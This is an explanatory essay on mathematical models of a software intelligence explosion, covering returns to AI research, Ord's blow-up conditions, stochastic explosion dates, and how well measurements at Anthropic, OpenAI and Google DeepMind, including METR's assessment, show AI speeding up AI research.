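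American corn is an example of the second case. According to an essay published by the OECD, yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort hardly changed. The annual growth rate therefore fell from about 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Some economists count this as ideas getting harder to find, while others say that steady absolute gains mean they aren't. The two descriptions are equivalent in the equation, since both correspond to β = 1.

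Next, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down but never stops in this equation. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is greater than 1.

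If research labour doubles at regular intervals, software quality, *A*, eventually settles into steady growth, with *r* doublings for each doubling of labour. With r = 1.4, ten doublings of labour bring fourteen doublings of software quality. In a fully automated laboratory, these would supply fourteen doublings of labour, more than the ten that produced them. With r = 0.8, ten doublings of labour bring only eight of software quality, so each round of the loop would bring fewer doublings than the last.

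A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, but growth can still accelerate. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not refute an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's stronger point is that the growth must last while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because progress will hit computational and physical limits, but they say nobody knows how far away those limits are.

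### Seventeen months to ten times the pace

To estimate how fast the loop might run, Chan and colleagues averaged published central estimates from three fields of AI research, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The evidence for these figures is thin, as the next section discusses. These values make *r* about 1.39 and λ − β 0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

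| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Software quality, start = 1 | Pace of progress, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15.2 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 512 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 18.9 | about 1 million | 223 |

Progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks. The lengths of all the doublings, continued without end, add up to

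4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months,

and at that date the equation gives an infinite *A*. The two dates are close together for a simple reason. In this equation the time left before the infinite value shrinks in proportion as the growth rate rises, so when progress is ten times faster, nine-tenths of the time has gone.

The same *r* can give very different dates. If both exponents were half as large, with λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, *r* would be unchanged, but each doubling would take 87 per cent as long as the last. Progress would become ten times faster after 32 months instead of 17, and the infinite value would come after nearly 36. This matters because λ = 1.40 is suspiciously high. Doubling the number of researchers would then immediately make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's original model has λ at 1 or below, on the grounds that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's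 work and get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues also list such duplication among the obstacles to an explosion.

The calculation also starts from the present pace of progress, so the 17 months could be too long. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divide the process into two stages. Soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would immediately speed up progress. Whether progress then accelerates further depends on *r*. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could run between 2 million and 200 million automated researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Their 17-month figure leaves out both this initial jump and any shortage of computing power for experiments.

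How much progress speeds up depends on how long *r* stays above 1. If *r* fell to 1 after software quality had doubled three times, progress would settle at 2.3 times its starting pace, a useful gain that few people would call an explosion. For progress to become ten times faster, *r* would have to stay near its starting value while software quality rose several hundredfold.

### Why nobody believes the nineteenth month

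Chan and colleagues reject the infinite value. They write that, in the limit, such models imply that infinite labour yields infinite progress in finite time. This can't happen in practice, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast. Economists have also tested these models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so there is little reason to trust them when *A* doubles every week.

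The equation becomes unrealistic long before the nineteenth month because it has no term for the time it takes to build and test anything. In the equation, each improvement enlarges the research workforce immediately. The third doubling in the worked example takes 2.6 months, but a large training run can now take three months or more. The twentieth doubling takes about 19 hours. Engineers can make some improvements without a new training run, by refining an existing model or the software around it, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

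The quantity *A* is poorly defined. When an improvement makes AI cheaper to run, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. When it makes AI more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, an assumption they call questionable. It may undervalue gains in capability, because even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. It may instead overvalue them, because some software improvements may work well only on ever larger computers, and these improvements would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

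### Growth faster than exponential without an infinite value

The infinite value also depends on the form of the equation, which economists chose partly for convenience. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens when the growth of *A* can be any function of *A*, written dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb a small step dA is dA/f(A). The time to climb all the way from the starting level A₀ is therefore the sum of these steps,

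t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

If this integral is finite, *A* becomes infinite at the date t*. Otherwise it never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The integral is infinite for f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and finite for f(A) = A^1.39, the case in the worked example. (Ord writes *r* for this exponent, 1 + λ − β, and not for the ratio λ/β. The two are almost equal here because β is close to 1.) The function f(A) = A log(A) lies between these cases. It gives growth faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so *A* never reaches infinity at a finite date. Instead, the number of zeros in *A* doubles at regular intervals, so *A* goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million.

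Such growth could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord found that Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation. Although many people associate Kurzweil with the singularity, he thought it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. If the equation is continuous, though, only a narrow range of functions produces this kind of growth, and a small change in the returns to research would lead to a different kind.

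### Rounds that take time

When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback builds into a howl in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. The equivalent step in AI research is much longer, because a company has to train, test and deploy a system before that system can help develop its successor.

If *A* grows in rounds that never get shorter than some minimum, it can't become infinite by a given date, however large the gains. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If it grows in rounds lasting one unit each, with the square added at the end of every round, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. These numbers rise extremely fast, but each is finite, and only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

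Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the length of round *n*, and ΔAₙ the amount that round adds to *A*. Then *A* becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the round lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up to infinity.

If the round lengths add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish before some date. If the gains also add up without limit, *A* passes every finite level by that date. If the round lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, *A* has a ceiling.

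Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, a million rounds take about fourteen years, and the total time keeps rising without limit. *A* therefore never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies it by an astronomical number. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds finish within two years, and *A* becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1.

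The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had described a case of this kind in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the work of improving them. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes them one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

Chalmers distinguished this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, since faster designers are not necessarily more intelligent, and he showed how the two could combine. If every doubling of speed also brought a 10 per cent gain in intelligence, both would pass every finite level within the same four years. Ord notes that Hans Moravec later relaxed Solomonoff's assumption that the *n*th generation of machines is 2ⁿ times as fast as the first. Speed would still pass every finite level in a finite time if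 that generation were only n² times as fast, but not if it were only *n* times as fast.

Chip factories take years to build, so the time per round will not fall to zero when rounds involve new chips. Software rounds vary more in length. Ord's examples range from decades for a new way of printing chips, to months for a better training method, to seconds for changes to the scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the system changes. If the generation time reaches a minimum while each round still multiplies *A* by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential at machine speed. As *A* nears a limit, growth slows and *A* levels off.

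A minimum generation time removes the infinite value but still allows very fast growth. If Solomonoff's doublings can never take less than a month, they take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. From then on, the machines become about 4,000 times faster every year until they reach some other limit. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress each year.

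### What can a curve reveal about its own future?

Ord treats an infinite value as physicists often do, as a sign of where a model must break down. Some part of the system that the equation omits must come to dominate its behavior before t*. The equation can still model the earlier period well, just as an exponential describes the early spread of an infection that later levels off.

An infinite value is sometimes harmless because it comes from the choice of measure. A system that fails on one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure. At one failure in a thousand it completes about a thousand, and when it stops failing the number is infinite, although its reliability has only risen from 90 per cent to 100. Ord thinks the "time horizon" of the evaluation group METR, a widely used measure based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite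 for the tasks in the test while the system was still worse than people at other things.

The choice of measure also affects Thorstad's argument. He cites a review of chess and Go programs in which computing power rose exponentially while playing strength, measured in Elo points, rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves like that, even exponential growth in computing power produces unimpressive gains. But Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Chalmers had similarly conceded that his own argument fails if one measures intelligence on a suitably compressed scale.

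The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much research a system can do, which a chess rating doesn't show. Using the logarithm of *A* instead of *A* can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Ord shows that it doesn't change whether the quantity becomes infinite, because a number and its logarithm rise without limit together.

Suppose observers agree on a measure and find that it grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Under the standard equation, a rising growth rate means that the measure will eventually become infinite. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, the measure would never become infinite. Whether it does depends on the whole curve, and fast growth over one stretch can make up for slow growth over another. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm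 nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. Such measurements are still some evidence. Ord's conclusion is a mathematical version of Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, and it counts equally against sceptics who point to a stretch of slow progress.

Shrinking doubling times are just as ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory's rounds always take six months and multiply *A* by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The average doubling time halves each round, from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then about three weeks. Doubling times also halve in Solomonoff's case, where *A* becomes infinite in a finite time, but *A* can't do that in the laboratory because the rounds have a fixed length. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

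### An explosion date with chance in it

All these equations treat progress as deterministic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, keep the feedback law used by Chan and colleagues but let improvements arrive at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Each improvement multiplies *A* by the same factor, for example 1.1, and the average rate of arrival is proportional to A^ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the growth exponent λ − β, or 0.39 in the worked example. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

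In this model, *A* is certain to become infinite if *r* is above 1 and certain not to otherwise. Chance has a large effect on the date, however, and the size of that effect depends on the size of the improvements. The figures below come from Li and colleagues, who stress that the figures are meant to illustrate the mathematics, not to forecast AI progress.

| Each improvement raises A by | Average explosion date | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance of explosion within a year |
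|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | about 20% |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel out if progress consists of many small steps, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, one long wait near the beginning can delay everything by a year or more. The 19-month date in the worked example is the average for improvements that each double *A*. Li and colleagues also found that the 4.5-month figure is ambiguous. If it describes the initial growth rate rather than the time the first doubling takes, the equation without chance reaches infinity after 16.65 months.

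As the date approaches, forecasts become more precise in absolute terms, but their relative uncertainty stays the same, even for an observer who knows every parameter. If each improvement doubles *A*, for example, the expected wait at the start is 19 months, with a 90 per cent range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. When the expected wait has fallen to 19 days, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 days. The relative uncertainty stays constant because each improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole.

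Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the explosion date. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the worked example the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late.

Uncertainty about *r* itself makes a single forecast date a poor summary of the model. Li and colleagues took one published range of estimates, from about 0.7 to 2.1, and turned it into a probability distribution in which *r* has a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. If it is above 1, the median date is about 17 months away, but there is a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. Every one of these cases ends in an explosion, but the average wait is infinite because values of *r* only just above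 1 can delay the date almost without limit.

### Delays and diverted effort

Li and colleagues also added a fixed delay *D* to the deterministic equation, so that an improvement enlarges the research workforce only after the time it takes to put a new system to work. *A* then never becomes infinite, whatever the value of *r*. If the delay is three months, the workforce over the next three months depends only on *A* over the previous three. Those values were finite, so *A* is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Ord's theorem likewise rules out an infinite value when rounds have a fixed length.

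Growth is still very fast even with a three-month delay. If r = 1.386, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so *A* goes from a thousand to a million in that time and from a million to a trillion in the next 6.4 months. The proof also applies only if every path by which AI speeds up research has the delay.

Like delay, moving researchers to other work changes the equation. If half of the automated workforce always worked on something else, such as safety, the explosion would still come but would take about 2.6 times as long. The diverted share would have to keep rising to turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, reaching 47 per cent when *A* is ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times that level. Li and colleagues add that slower growth in *A* would not by itself mean that safety research was keeping up.

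### How soon could an observer tell?

Someone who sees improvements arriving faster and faster may be watching an explosion, or may be watching steady progress with a lucky run. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell the two apart. In one hypothesis, improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate. In the other, each improvement raises the rate of the next by a fixed factor, whose natural logarithm is

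ℓ = ε × log(1 + h),

where *h* is the size of an improvement. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n = (12 z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3),

where *z* is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error, a false alarm or a missed explosion.

The exponent of two-thirds comes from the way evidence accumulates. By the *k*th improvement, the logarithm of the rate has drifted by *k*ℓ, and the evidence in a single waiting time grows with the square of that drift. The total evidence from *n* improvements therefore grows as ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed to reach a fixed amount of evidence scales as ℓ^(−2/3).

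If each improvement raises *A* by 10 per cent and the growth exponent is 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or about 0.037. The first factor in the formula is then 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements, by which time *A* has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁹, or about 16. An exact calculation gives 30 improvements, which take 11.4 months on average and leave about 5.6 months before the explosion date. With improvements of 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 but has an answer after 6.6 months, about ten months before the explosion date. With improvements that double *A*, the observer needs only nine, but the ninth arrives after 17.3 months on average, when progress is more than ten times faster and less than two months remain.

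These figures assume an observer far better placed than any real one. The observer sees every improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. All improvements are the same size, the waiting times are independent, and neither computing power nor data ever runs short. The observer also knows the original rate of arrival, the exact value of ℓ in the accelerating case, and that any acceleration began with the first improvement on record. The observer chooses between only two possibilities, and does so once, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. An official who checked after every improvement would raise more false alarms than the formula allows for.

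Relaxing these assumptions mostly makes the task harder. If the observer doesn't know the original rate, Li and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that about 1.6 times as many improvements are needed, or roughly 46 in the 10 per cent case. If ℓ could be any positive number, however small, no fixed number of improvements is enough. A real monitor might do better by using information that the model leaves out, such as how the companies do their research. But to apply the formula, a monitor would need to decide what counts as one improvement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size *h* doesn't correspond to anything that can be measured directly.

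## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough?

Researchers who want to measure the feedback loop have historical data on how AI software improved as research effort grew, and figures that AI companies collect about their own work. This evidence is rougher than a series of equal improvements that could be timed, which real laboratories don't produce.

People discussing this evidence often conflate three claims. The weakest is that AI helps researchers with tasks such as writing code. A stronger claim is that this help makes models improve faster. The strongest is that the speed-up sustains itself, so progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped hiring and buying chips.

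*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with a laboratory's staff and chips held fixed. If the laboratory's models then improved at twice the old pace every year, AI would have sped up progress, but the acceleration would have stopped. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if they improved at twice the old pace in the first year, three times in the second and five times in the third. The leading companies keep adding staff and chips, so researchers have to infer whether this would happen rather than observe it directly.

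### What past research implies

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. They usually measure software by the computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and effort by the number of people in the field.

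According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists two of these values alongside estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Study | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
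| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from the work of Erdil and colleagues that the returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software, but that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

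A count of people leaves out computing power, or "compute". Researchers had far more compute for experiments each year, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to people probably came from that. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In figures that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collect, software efficiency about tripled each year, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold, and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. If staff alone drove the progress, then

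r = ln 3 / ln 2.3 ≈ 1.3.

Now suppose that staff and compute contributed equally, a split chosen only for illustration. Effort then grew faster than the headcount did, and each doubling of it brought 1.08 doublings of software quality. But on a fixed stock of chips only the labour half of the effort can grow, so the relevant value is

r = ½ × ln 3 / (½ ln 2.3 + ½ ln 3.3) ≈ 0.54.

The same history therefore implies an acceleration under one assumption and a slowdown under the other. Using headcount can also cause the opposite error, making the estimate of *r* too low. This happens if a company hired salespeople faster than researchers, because its research effort then grew more slowly than its staff.

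Much of the disagreement about *r* is about whether better software lets the same chips run more experiments. The value of 0.54 is based on the assumption that it doesn't, but Eth and Davidson point out that in the past it has. If doubling software quality lets the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, the experimental half of the effort grows as well, and *r* returns to 1.08.

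### Chips, data and time

Experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies use for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace experimental compute with labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input easily replaces the other. Suppose the two inputs are weighted equally, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips. Research output rises about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2, and about 32-fold if it is 1. If it is 0.5, output never quite doubles, however much labour the laboratory adds.

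Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate the real figure. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and may get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

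Compute for training could be a limit too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small scale, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. Some improvements may thus pay off only in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

C = min(A, T) × T,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in the algorithms achieves nothing. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the finding. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and on a fixed stock they might look for different ones.

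Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. AI research is partly like coding in this respect, since an AI agent can change a training method and see whether the result improves. Biology is harder because the checks often require slow, expensive laboratory work.

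Training runs also take months, but Eth and Davidson expect that more efficient software could shorten them. When software efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, so a company that keeps shortening its training runs gives up some of the improvement it could have made in each.

### Cheaper work and new tasks

The standard growth equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

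Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited compute, research output can't exceed the output of the human researchers alone by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61 in Tadepalli's baseline. When AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the human level. When it can do nine-tenths of them, the ceiling is about 370 times that level. But capability alone isn't enough either. A fixed stock of chips has to spread over more and more tasks, and without gains in efficiency it can't support a growing population of AI researchers. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and an explosion requires both values to be above 1.

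Measuring capability is hard because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. He combines it with data on how long METR's test tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. If people still had to do half the work, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling, 8 per cent after two and 3.2 per cent after three. The share never reaches zero, but in this model an explosion only requires it to shrink fast enough.

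The baseline value of *r* is 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both values exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

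In Tadepalli's model, "compute" means only the compute that runs automated researchers. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is too high if either shortage is serious.

### Loops that reinforce each other

Software that can't sustain an acceleration on its own might do so together with hardware. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *H* the amount of computing hardware, and suppose that

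dS/dt = S^0.8 × H^0.3 and dH/dt = H^0.8 × S^0.3.

Growth accelerates only when both loops run together. If only *S* doubles, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. That is less than the doubling in *S*, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *S* and *H* both double, the pace rises by a factor of 2^1.1, or 2.14, and the percentage growth rate goes up.

In 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the condition for growth to accelerate with any number of such loops. Cunningham and colleagues describe the method as arranging all the exponents in a square table and calculating its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network. Growth accelerates when the eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1. Chan and colleagues report a further result, that fast enough automation of both software and hardware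 research could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Revenue creates another feedback loop, since better models earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop. The economic loops also depend on public consent. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data centre projects.

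### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues used existing data for a rough test of the software loop. An acceleration sustains itself if the product of three factors is greater than 1:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort rises,
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable,
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves.

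They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The first factor is about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last is about 6.5, meaning that AI gains about 6.5 ECI points when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

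The best available comparison uses Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 per cent a point, and reaching 15 per cent a point would require a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

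This verdict could change in either direction. One recent estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' tables has software efficiency rising tenfold a year. That would make the first factor 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the reported 9 per cent. But they think the fourfold gain behind the 9 per cent is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4 per cent a point. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, so the latest models may add more per point than the first ones did.

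### What the companies report

Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The second figure is better evidence about the feedback loop of AI improving AI, because it covers whole pieces of work, but outsiders can't check it in detail. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic rated how far AI had automated each of 378 categories of model research tasks, but published only the overall shares.

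Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needs as much other work as before, they could finish only twice as many projects even if coding took no time. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one participant observed that the output of useful code could then at most double. An eightfold rise means that engineers now write code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less. They might, for instance, test far more ideas without finding good ones any faster.

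Staff surveys are meant to measure productivity itself, but people are poor judges of it. In a trial of early-2025 tools by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Today's systems are much better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about the later survey that produced the fourfold figure, including about what the question was and how long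 people spent on it.

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This is good evidence that the company finds these systems useful, since it could have used the compute for something else. But the figure measures an input to research rather than its output. Without the starting share, we also can't tell whether it rose from, say, 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

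Google says that its staff use AI to some degree in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that using AI to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements may be true, because AI can contribute a lot to each model without making models arrive faster than the old trend. The measured trend is better evidence than an interview remark, although the company measured it itself.

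### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

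The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The drop may be because earlier scores understated how capable Anthropic's models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

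METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Researchers at the company told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that they saw "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access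 to companies later if it criticised redactions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This wording did not show how close the estimate was to 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put its central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that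 catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

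Cotra treats capability as the product of software efficiency and training compute, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of software progress takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra arrives at a range of four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also run out faster when research speeds up, so she raises her estimate for the present to roughly ten.

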